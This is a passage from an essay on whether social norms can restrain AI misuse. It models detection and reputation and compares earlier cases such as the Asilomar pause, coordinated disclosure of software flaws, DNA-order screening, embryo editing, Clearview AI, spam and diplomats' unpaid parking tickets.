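None of these groups was entirely without law. New York courts uphold the diamond dealers' agreement to use private arbitration and can enforce the rulings. Officials in Shasta County warned ranchers that the county might make them liable for the damage if their cattle kept straying. But dealers rarely asked a court to enforce a ruling, and Bernstein concludes that they stayed honest mainly because they feared for their reputations. The four cases are therefore good evidence that norms can provide most of the restraint, at least where the condition holds.

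### Anonymous users of a downloaded model

The condition mostly fails for someone who downloads a model and runs it in private.

For the group to detect a breach, someone has to notice the harm and trace it to the person responsible. A hospital will notice that someone has locked its records, but it may never find out who did it. If the chance of noticing is 90% and the chance of tracing the attack is 2%, then d is 0.018. Careless people still get caught, like the novice hacker who had Claude edit a CV with his full name on it, but more careful ones are harder to find.

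Other users also have little reason to punish the attacker. When a farmer takes too much water, his neighbours have less. But when someone uses a model to rob a hospital, the victim is outside the group of users, and the model remains as useful to them as before. Users might suffer indirectly if misuse led governments to restrict open models, but that harm would be spread over so many people that few would try to find the culprits.

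Exclusion is hardly possible because the attacker already has the model, nobody can take it back, and the people who downloaded it don't form a group that could expel anyone. With b at zero, the largest gain an attacker would resist is also zero, even if detection is certain. An attacker also doesn't need a long future with other users. If δ is 0.5 instead of 0.9, a member with b = 10 and an even chance of detection resists gains only up to 5, compared with 45.

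In their work on shared resources, Ostrom and her colleagues found that people who did not know one another and could not communicate effectively behaved much as models of selfish individuals predict. Her first design principle for managing such resources is a clear boundary between users and everyone else, which a public download removes.

But the anonymous user also belongs to other groups. An accountant who attacked a hospital could lose her job, her friends and perhaps her marriage. If these are worth 1,000 a year to her, then at δ = 0.9 her future is worth 9,000, and even a detection chance of 0.018 deters gains of up to 162. People with little to lose lack this restraint, and some groups reward misuse. A successful break-in can improve a hacker's reputation on a criminal forum.

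### Groups where reputation still counts

Maintainers of open-source software can enforce norms much more easily. Many of them work under the same name for years, their changes are public, and a project can withdraw someone's right to contribute. In April 2021 a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, banned the University of Minnesota from contributing because researchers there had submitted deliberately flawed changes to test whether reviewers would notice. The researchers apologised, and because the ban covered the whole university, other people there had a reason to watch what their colleagues were doing. But the deception came to light because the researchers had written a paper about it, which an attacker would not have done.

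An attacker can also build up a reputation in order to exploit it. Even in a good community, reputation doesn't restrain people who can abandon it. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 they hid code in the tool that would have let an intruder into many of the computers running it. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the code while investigating why logins had become slightly slower. The exposure destroyed Jia Tan's reputation, but nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

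Maintainers could still do a good deal about AI misuse, such as refusing to host attack tools or excluding people who publish versions of a model with its refusals removed. These norms would affect people who want to stay in the community and might need its help later. Someone else could host the same files, so the norms would make misuse less convenient without preventing it.

The companies that develop models meet the first requirement easily. Everyone notices when one of them publishes a powerful model, so d is close to 1. But a company that breaks the norm loses too little, because other developers have no membership to withdraw from it, and the release may bring it customers. If developers depended on one another for something valuable, such as shared safety research or early warnings about attacks, they could make continued access conditional on careful releases.

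### Conscience

Conscience can restrain people when there is no chance of detection. Suppose that the guilt someone would feel about hurting a stranger is as bad for them as a loss of c. They will then resist when the gain is at most

c + d × δb/(1−δ)

If c is large enough, the norm can hold even when d and b are both zero. Most people who could use AI to hurt a stranger probably never consider it, and that has little to do with the police or their reputation.

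The groups that police themselves also have this advantage. Shasta County ranchers said it "isn't right" to feed cattle on a neighbour's grass, and chefs talked of honour. An elderly Israeli diamond dealer told Bernstein that when he entered the trade, nobody decent would have considered doing business dishonestly. He thought people now kept to that standard because it was profitable. If he was right, conscience helped to create a norm that self-interest later maintained, and a community of AI users might develop similarly if membership became valuable.

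However, c differs from person to person and is lowest in the people a norm most needs to restrain. Conscience can also favour the harmful act. Aum Shinrikyo's members believed they were serving a higher purpose, so an appeal to act morally might not have stopped them.

### How a new norm could arise

People don't need a new norm to know that poisoning is wrong, but they may be less sure about publishing a model with its refusals removed or sharing a tool useful to both defenders and attackers. Baronchelli (2023), in *Shaping New Norms for AI*, describes three ways a norm can begin. A government can impose it, an informal institution such as a university can adopt it for its members, or it can emerge as many people adjust to one another without anyone in charge. He warns that AI is changing much faster than norms usually form.

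Informal institutions can act quickly. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, several leading scientific publishers decided that it could not be listed as an author, and some policies required researchers to disclose its use. Baronchelli notes that publishers can hardly check compliance, which is again the problem of a low d. He also expects institutions to copy whichever one acts first or has the most prestige, so a hasty rule can become standard before anyone has compared it with the alternatives.

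When nobody is in charge, several norms may compete for a long time before one gains a small lead and spreads rapidly to nearly everyone, even if it isn't the best. A committed minority can later overturn it. In one experiment that Baronchelli cites, the minority had to reach about 25% of the group, though some models suggest that a smaller minority would be enough.

The experiments may offer less hope for changing the culture around AI than they seem to, because they are about conventions, such as which name to use for something, where each person benefits from doing the same as everyone else. A thief gets no such benefit from joining the people who don't steal. A norm against misuse could therefore spread to almost everyone who had no wish to misuse AI without changing the behavior of those who did.

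### How many exceptions are tolerable?

Suppose that N people have access to a capable model, and that each has a probability p of committing a serious misuse with it in a given year. If each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's, the chance that nobody does so is (1−p)^N. The chance of at least one serious misuse is therefore

1 − (1−p)^N

The table starts with a p of one in a million and then halves it, as a very successful change in culture might do.

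| People with access | Expected incidents at one in a million | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

The value of a better culture depends on how much damage a single incident can do. With ten million people, halving p, each person's chance of causing an incident, reduces the expected number of incidents from ten to five. This is an excellent result if the incidents are frauds or break-ins, even though some would remain. But if a single incident could start a pandemic, the improvement is almost worthless, because the chance of at least one incident falls only from over 99.9% to 99.3%.

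With ten million people, p would have to fall a thousandfold, to one in a billion, to bring the risk down to 1%. Limiting access to 10,000 people would achieve the same reduction without changing anyone's behaviour, if those people were no more dangerous than the rest. This makes it attractive to control access to the most dangerous capabilities, although dissidents and small defenders would be among those who lose it. The hardware needed to run the largest open-weight models already limits N.

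Nobody knows the value of p. It combines the chance that a person wants to do serious harm, the chance that they try, and the chance that they succeed. For comparison, the world has more than 50 murders a year per million people, but most murderers have a particular victim in mind and no interest in killing strangers on a large scale. In biology, the chance of success must account for failure in the laboratory, which was common among the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

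Assuming independence is also unrealistic. If the ten expected offenders always acted in groups of five, there would be two expected groups, and the chance of at least one incident would be 86%. But a widely reported attack could inspire imitators, and a war could make many people more willing to attack at the same time. Uncertainty about p matters even more. If p is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion, the overall chance of an incident among ten million people is about 50%.

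### When the person who causes harm means well

Exceptions can occur even in a group where nobody intends harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could take a step that affects the rest. The curse is that if each relies on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group.

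The developer who publishes a dangerous model is likely to be the one who most underestimates the danger. This resembles the winner's curse at auctions, with which *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins. The winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose publishing a model would do 1 unit of net harm. Each developer's estimate of the effect is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single developer would wrongly expect a benefit about 16% of the time. If ten developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 82%. So a norm of withholding dangerous models can fail even if every developer sincerely accepts it, because they may disagree about which models are dangerous.

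The proposed remedy, a principle of conformity, is itself a norm. Under it, someone in this position should give weight to what the others think, for instance by going ahead only if most of them agree. Well-meaning people have a reason to follow it even if nobody enforces it. Connor Leahy did something similar when he consulted others about his copy of GPT-2.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a general rule of conformity would hold back progress. Its examples of people who did good by defying those around them include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It quotes Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conceding that universal conformity might not have been a net benefit in the past. People already face strong pressure to conform, so an occasional overconfident dissenter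 may bring the amount of independent action closer to the best level.

This is a good objection to conformity as a general rule, but it is less persuasive about publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A company that withholds a model by mistake can still publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone. The essay acknowledges that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though it describes altruists acting alone as at most a minor part of that problem.

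A reader's comment under the essay points out that the argument assumes everyone is pursuing the common good, which is often untrue. AI developers also want customers and prestige, so one might publish a model even if it correctly judged that the release would do harm. Asking other developers for their opinion would not be enough to prevent that. The principle offers even less protection against a user who wants to hurt people.

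### A world that cannot afford exceptions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the most extreme case, in which nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make, for example by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Most people would never have used one, but with so many people able to, somebody would have destroyed a city, and others would have followed.

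Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop people from committing crimes in secret, there is no effective global governance, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying out such an attack, the expected number of attacks would be eight, and the chance of at least one would be over 99.9%.

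Bostrom discusses changing people's motives as one response. For a weapon as easy to make as the one in his example, the change would have to reach almost everyone, and he doubts that this is practical. He therefore considers much stronger global governance, and surveillance that could catch people while they were still preparing an attack.

One objection is that nobody has shown that such a technology exists or ever will exist, and Bostrom offers the claim only as a hypothesis. His example also leaves out resilience, which reduces the damage when someone breaks the norm without requiring anyone to behave better.

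The surveillance could also be worse than the danger. A government able to watch everyone could crush its opponents, and one bad ruler with that power might do more harm than many private criminals. Bostrom acknowledges this risk, which is a strong reason not to build such a system against a threat that remains hypothetical.

Hacking does not yet look like the kind of case Bostrom fears. Miessler's list has 289 attacks involving AI. Some did serious damage, but society has survived all of them. A norm that prevented half of the next 289 would be well worth having, even if it never restrained the worst offenders. The same would not be true of a norm against making weapons from viruses, if AI ever enabled ordinary users to build them, because the first person to break it could kill millions of people before a vaccine was ready.

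## How did norms alone fare with earlier technologies?

Ranchers and diamond dealers deal with the same people for decades. People who take up a new technology often have no such ties, so their norms are a better guide to what culture might do for AI. Three norms have held at least partly: the pause in recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, the private reporting of software flaws, and the screening of DNA orders. Three others failed once somebody chose to ignore them: those against starting pregnancies with edited embryos, releasing a search engine for faces, and advertising in internet discussion groups.

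The norms that failed mostly lacked an institution that controlled money, materials or access. People believed in them as sincerely as in the norms that held.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to splice together a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and a virus that infects bacteria, then put the result into *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted more colleagues and postponed the experiment.

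Splicing soon became much easier. In July 1974 Berg and a small group of leading biologists publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. About 150 molecular biologists then met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards, though four or five voted against.

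The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* makes the more cautious claim that there were no known violations.

Several things made this norm easy to keep. It lasted about seven months, and few laboratories had the technique. The researchers would have been the first to fall ill if something went wrong. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) also paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its support. Within a day of the end of the Asilomar meeting, an NIH committee adopted the scientists' statement as interim rules for the laboratories the government supported.

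Full guidelines followed in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment with a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Congress considered sixteen bills on the subject over several years and passed none. The guidelines did not bind privately funded researchers, but they generally followed them anyway. Cook-Deegan thinks these researchers were worried about the hazard at first, and later understood that a breach could turn the public against the whole field.

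A sense of duty can't be the full explanation, because some virus researchers had recently broken a similar promise. In the early 1970s, NIH agreed to share certain potentially hazardous viruses with outside scientists who signed a pledge on how they would handle them. Fredrickson notes that a number of the scientists broke that pledge.

### Two breaches of the NIH guidelines

The first known breach happened in early 1977 at the University of California, San Francisco. Two young researchers, Axel Ullrich and Peter Seeburg, cloned rat genes with a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan accepts that they misunderstood the rule at first. But Ullrich learned of the problem on 4 February and did not destroy his bacteria until 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and in May his superiors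 announced the result to the press without mentioning the breach. A reporter at *Science* made it public on 30 September. If a breach in a prominent laboratory could stay hidden from the public for half a year, others may have gone unnoticed, including during the voluntary pause.

The second breach was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), put recombinant genes into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. UCLA's review committee had been considering a similar proposal for a year and had not approved it. The Israeli committee had approved a version without recombinant genes, and Cline told his Israeli colleagues about the change only afterwards.

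Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, including one from which NIH withheld $162,283. For three years he also had to attach the investigators' report to applications for related work. A government appeals board upheld the withholding even though he had paid for the experiments partly with non-federal money, because the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that NIH supported (DAB, 1982).

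Cline had a great deal to lose, and the people who could take it away knew what he had done. Diamond dealers stay honest under the same condition, except that their club, rather than a funder, can punish them. Even so, Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have obeyed indefinitely. He thinks more of them would have broken the guidelines if the rules had been more burdensome or had been revised less readily as evidence came in.

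### Private reporting of software flaws

Hackers have no common funder, yet their norm of coordinated disclosure has lasted for more than twenty years. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing the details.

In the 1990s researchers often published software flaws at once because companies ignored private reports, and the companies accused them of arming criminals. The two sides gradually settled on deadlines. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after receiving them. Two years later Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal drafted a common procedure for disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began in 2014 with a 90-day deadline.

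The deadline gives each side a reason to cooperate. A company that does nothing will see the flaw published before it has a fix. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021, and by early 2022 the makers had fixed 351 of them (93%). The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021.

Researchers who wait also receive public credit, which helps them find work, and they often receive money. Netscape offered rewards for finding flaws in its browser as early as 1995, and such bug bounties are now common. Google paid nearly $12 million to more than 600 researchers in 2024. When the American defence department invited hackers to test some of its websites in 2016, more than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 valid flaws.

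Following the norm used to be legally risky. In 2008 Boston's transit authority got a court order to stop three students from presenting flaws in its ticketing system. Since 2016 an exemption in American copyright law has protected much good-faith security research. In 2020 the US government told most civilian federal agencies to publish disclosure policies and promise not to pursue people who followed them, and in 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main hacking statute. These protections remove a penalty for reporting flaws but don't require anyone to report them.

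The norm of reporting software flaws to the maker has never covered everyone. In 2015 a broker called Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to break into iPhones remotely, and it sold such techniques to government customers. Apple's own reward programme, which opened the following year, paid at most $200,000. Intelligence agencies also keep flaws secret for their own use. The US National Security Agency reportedly used one in Windows for more than five years before it told Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

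So coordinated disclosure works mainly among people who want credit for their discoveries. AI is now putting pressure on the disclosure timetable, as the experiment with Firefox's fixes showed.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A customer could buy the pieces of a deadly virus this way. In 2009 several of these companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who their customers are. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's capacity. The American government issued guidance in 2010, but compliance was voluntary.

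Screening costs money and doesn't benefit customers with ordinary orders, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver faster than its competitors. The consortium can expel such a company, but most customers would probably not notice.

Nobody outside the companies can see which orders they refuse, so the best evidence comes from tests. In 2006, before the consortium existed, a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home in London. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a larger test in 2023 with the FBI's approval. They ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple tricks to disguise them, and 36 suppliers sent the fragments.

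Many of the 36 companies screened their orders but missed the disguised fragments, so the test is better evidence of weak detection than of bad faith. The fragments were harmless until someone joined them and grew a virus, which takes considerable laboratory skill. But a norm gives little protection against a customer who plans ahead if companies that sincerely try to follow it can't detect disguised orders.

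AI has made detection harder. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI design tools to rewrite 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, so that the DNA looked different but the protein might still work. Screening programs missed many of the new versions, but after an update they caught about 97% of those most likely to work. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. It also borrowed the practice of coordinated disclosure, and told suppliers and the makers of screening software long before it published.

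The United States came close to enforcing the norm through research funding, much as NIH had done after Asilomar. A framework published in April 2024 would have required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. That left suppliers with voluntary guidance and no general legal duty to screen. Britain's guidance of October 2024 was also voluntary, while the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Laboratories can also now buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on the premises, so the supplier may have no order to screen.

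### Editing embryos for pregnancy

The scientists who called for restraint over embryo editing knew about Asilomar. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, had made it practical to change the genes of a human embryo, and the child's descendants could inherit the change. In March 2015 two groups urged researchers not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. The group publishing in *Science* included Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar. In December an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until safety was better understood and there was broad social agreement.

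They lacked the power over funding that had backed the NIH guidelines. Cook-Deegan describes how the American government refused to pay for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for most of the period from the 1970s to 1997. Federally funded laboratories seem to have obeyed, but the research moved to private clinics that relied on patients' fees, so the government lost most of its influence over the people best able to edit an embryo and implant it.

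On 25 November 2018, journalists and He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, revealed that he had edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV and that twin girls had been born. He had prepared videos about it. The norm against such work had failed to expose it, even though several scientists abroad had known of his plans or the pregnancy, including some who shared the norm. The Associated Press later reported that He had told one of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, in April. Mello replied that he disapproved and would rather not hear more, but he did not make it public.

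A Chinese court found that He Jiankui had also forged ethics approvals to recruit couples, according to the New York Times account quoted in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. The court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports. By then a third edited child had been born. The court also convicted two colleagues. It held that none of the three was qualified to practise medicine and that they had broken national regulations in pursuit of fame and wealth, according to DW's *China jails scientists for gene-edited babies* (2019).

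A norm that works through reputation has trouble restraining someone who wants fame. He seems to have expected that being first would bring him more admiration than disgrace. It brought him more disgrace, but only after the children had been born.

### The companies that came later

Scientific opinion has barely changed since. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the organisers of a 2023 summit in London repeated that nobody had established the technique's safety. Yet in 2025 three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were openly pursuing it. At a meeting in Berkeley that June, the co-founder of another company said that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies had just estimated that it would take much more than a decade to understand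 the risks.

The scientists' norm also has less support outside science than inside it. In a 2020 survey of 20 countries, most people in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. An investor or a parent can easily find encouragement in that approval, although a majority in 16 of the same countries called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

In the United States, the firmest barrier to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is the law. For about a decade, Congress has used its annual spending bills to forbid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider any trial with edited embryos, and nobody can lawfully start such a pregnancy without the agency's permission. Jewish World Review reports that there is no outright ban on editing embryos in the laboratory with private money. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the most precise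 editing tools, also forbids licensees to use them on inherited DNA.

Companies can try to get around these barriers. Bootstrap Bio discussed trials in Honduras, and Preventive reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates. But lack of money and internal disputes have stopped more of them than disapproval has. Bootstrap Bio shut down in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics soon afterwards, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and within the law. The center objects in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that she has cited state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal limits. Stein (2026) reports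 in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* that Origin was testing its method on cells in New York by September 2026.

### A search engine for faces

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built a tool that could identify people from photographs but had withheld it because of how people might use it. Facebook later tested an app that let employees identify colleagues by pointing a phone at them, and kept it inside the company. No law required either decision. Both followed an industry norm among a few large companies that had the pictures, the engineers and a public reputation to protect.

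Others soon gained the same advantages. Researchers published better methods of recognising faces, and anyone could copy billions of labelled photographs from web pages. In 2016 a Russian app called FindFace let people match a stranger's photograph to a profile on VKontakte, the country's largest social network. The following year Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded the company that became Clearview AI.

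Clearview copied pictures from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and many other sites, mostly in breach of their terms of use, and sold police the ability to search them. Hardly anyone outside police forces knew about the company until Kashmir Hill wrote about it in *The New York Times* in January 2020. By then it had over three billion images, and more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. It did this with about $7 million from investors, which would be a trivial sum for Google.

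The large companies then demanded that Clearview stop copying from their sites and delete what it had. It refused, claiming a constitutional right to collect public information. Their disapproval had little effect because Clearview did not need their goodwill. It already had the photographs, and its customers were police forces that wanted the face search Google had declined to offer.

Courts and regulators did more, though not everywhere. Clearview agreed in 2022, under an Illinois law on biometric data, to stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database, but it could still sell to police in most states. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million that year, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the European Union and disputed that the rules applied to it. PimEyes,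 another face search engine, was open to anyone who paid for a subscription.

Some people would not consider all of this misuse. Investigators have used Clearview to identify sexually abused children, and a norm is harder to defend when a large part of society doesn't share it. The companies' restraint delayed public face search by roughly five years, during which the United States passed no general federal law on it.

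### Advertising on the early internet

Spam is a useful test of the enforcement condition, because at first everybody could see the offence and who had committed it.

Until the early 1990s most people reached the internet through a university, an employer or a government laboratory, any of which could take their access away. The American government's main network also prohibited most commercial use. On Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion groups, users expected one another to stay on topic and not to advertise. New students arrived each September, broke the rules, and learned them from experienced users within a few weeks. From 1993, commercial services brought in newcomers all year round, far more than the experienced users could teach. Experienced users called this the September that never ended. In October 1995 Sally Hambridge of Intel published a guide to internet etiquette, which explained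 that many new users had not grown up with the internet's culture.

By then the norm against advertising had already failed in its best-known case. On 12 April 1994 two immigration lawyers in Arizona, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an advertisement for their services to more than 5,000 Usenet groups. Furious users sent so many complaints that they repeatedly crashed the computers of the couple's internet provider, which closed their account. A Norwegian programmer wrote software to delete the couple's messages.

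In the earlier formula, the chance of detection was 100%, but the couple placed no value on belonging to Usenet. They said the advertisement had brought in more than $100,000 of business, and they published a book on how to do the same. The most lasting penalty came from Canter's profession in 1997, when Tennessee disbarred him, partly because of the advertisement.

Spammers then moved to email, where they could hide their identities. By the time Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, unsolicited commercial messages had risen from about 7% of email in 2001 to more than half, according to the law's findings. The law prohibits false headers and deceptive subject lines, but lets a company send advertisements until the recipient asks it to stop. In 2024 spam still made up about 47% of the world's email, according to the security company Kaspersky.

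Most people see little spam because filters remove it first. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam and other malicious messages. Such filtering is the kind of resilience Schneier recommends.

To stop spam, a change in culture would have had to reach almost every recipient. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of a network that sent spam and tracked its messages. Nearly 350 million advertisements for a pharmacy produced 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million messages. Even if 90% of those buyers had learned to ignore spam, two or three would have remained, and sending the messages cost almost nothing.

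Restricting payments to spam sellers worked better. In 2011 Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and found that three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of them. When brand owners and card companies later put pressure on such banks, many sellers had trouble getting paid. Email providers have also begun to control entry again. Since 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove where their mail comes from and to keep complaints low. Unlike on Usenet, senders who refuse may be unable to reach most of their intended recipients.

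### The six cases compared

| Case | Who held the norm | What limited entry | How breaches came to light | Who broke it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists | Skill and NIH funding | A reporter; official inquiries | Nobody known during the pause; two laboratories later | Funder's rules, and lost grants for Cline |
| Software flaws | Security researchers and software makers | Little except skill | Publication, leaks and attacks | Brokers and intelligence agencies | Bounties and safe harbours; the norm largely lasts |
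| DNA orders | Most large suppliers | Synthesis equipment | Test orders | Suppliers that skip checks; many others miss disguised orders | Better software, but no general American duty to screen |
| Embryo editing | Scientific societies | Access to IVF | Journalists and He's own announcement | He Jiankui | Prison; start-ups still face the FDA barrier |
| Face search | A few large companies | Photographs and engineers, until both became easy to get | A reporter, for Clearview | FindFace, Clearview AI and PimEyes | Fines and a settlement, but searches continue |
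| Internet advertising | Early users | University and employer accounts, until 1993 | Everyone saw it | Canter and Siegel, then mass spammers | A weak law, effective filters and pressure on banks |

AI developers' norm of holding back dangerous models looks most like the norm on face search, since a single company outside the group can end it for everyone. As long as only a few companies can afford to train the best models, it also somewhat resembles the norm on recombinant DNA, because whoever supplies the chips or the money could set conditions. Radio regulation and the Biological Weapons Convention, where states made binding rules, raise different questions about enforcement.

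These six cases are well known because they led to a famous meeting, a scandal or a lawsuit, so they are not a random sample. Knowing the outcomes also makes it easy to choose examples that fit an explanation. A norm that quietly stopped people from building something leaves little record, as does a breach that nobody noticed. The even split between norms that held and norms that failed therefore doesn't show how often norms work. The cases also differ in more than their institutions: the biologists of 1974 put off their experiments for a few months, whereas Google would have had to keep its tool private permanently.

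## What happens when law is added, withdrawn or left unenforced?

Researchers can separate the effect of law from that of culture by comparing people from different cultures under the same law, or by comparing the same people before and after the law changes. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York have made both comparisons possible.

### Diplomats and parking tickets

Until late 2002, the New York authorities could ticket a diplomat's car but, because of diplomatic immunity, could not make the diplomat pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses these tickets to compare officials from 149 countries. It treats illegal parking under immunity as a small act of corruption, because the diplomats were abusing an official privilege for private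 gain. The diplomats were equally safe from punishment, and most of their missions were within a mile of the UN, so they competed for the same parking spaces.

Diplomats from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan left no tickets unpaid, while Kuwait's averaged 249 each per year and Egypt's 141. Diplomats from countries that experts and investors rated as more corrupt generally left more tickets unpaid. The expected number was about 80% lower for a country with Norway's corruption rating than for one with Nigeria's. The pattern remained after Fisman and Miguel adjusted for national income and region. It also appeared in tickets issued at night more than five blocks from the UN, when few diplomats were probably working.

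A country's corruption rating was a poor guide to how many tickets its own diplomats left unpaid, though. The simple correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18. Kuwait had a fairly good rating but many unpaid tickets, while Colombia and Ecuador had bad ratings and no unpaid tickets. The offences were also very concentrated. Kuwait and Egypt had 33 diplomats between them, about 2% of the total, but accounted for nearly a fifth of the unpaid tickets.

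In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to take the diplomatic plates off any car with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city enforced the rule against 30 countries. Unpaid tickets fell by more than 98%, and the monthly average per diplomat went from 0.90 to 0.02. Tickets had already become less common after the attacks of September 2001, but the drop in late 2002 was far larger. Fisman and Miguel conclude that in this setting enforcement mattered more than cultural differences.

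The cultural differences remained, however. Enforcement cut the number of tickets by roughly the same proportion whatever a country's rating. If one mission had been getting 100 tickets a year and another 20, they would be expected to get about 2 and 0.4 afterwards.

Norms also seem to have weakened without enforcement. The longer diplomats stayed in New York, the more tickets they left unpaid. The proportional increase was largest among those from less corrupt countries, though they started from a very low level. Fisman and Miguel suggest that newcomers gradually learned they could ignore tickets without being punished. The difference in increases between countries was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with their own earlier behaviour.

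The well-behaved diplomats may have feared punishment at home. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York over the whole period, most about the general problem. Diplomats who broke the rules early in their posting also left no sooner than others. Neither finding rules this explanation out. Even if it is right, the tickets still reflect what officials at home would tolerate.

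Parking offences are an imperfect guide to serious crime. Most people who would block a loading zone would never poison anyone, so the study probably understates how far conscience restrains people from serious harm. It also shows enforcement at its easiest, because the city knew which car had broken the rules and the owner needed the plates. Much the same is true of someone who misuses a closed model through their own account, but not of someone who runs a downloaded model in private, with no account to trace or withdraw.

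### American radio without a regulator

American radio lost its regulator in 1926. A 1912 law required broadcasters to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Herbert Hoover, who held that post in the 1920s, also assigned wavelengths and hours. The law gave him little power to do so, but most stations complied.

Zenith, a radio manufacturer, had permission to broadcast from its Chicago station for only two hours a week, so it moved the station to a wavelength that the United States had left for Canada. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover could not punish the company. In July the acting attorney general advised that Hoover had no authority over stations' wavelengths, power or hours, and Hoover stopped trying to control them.

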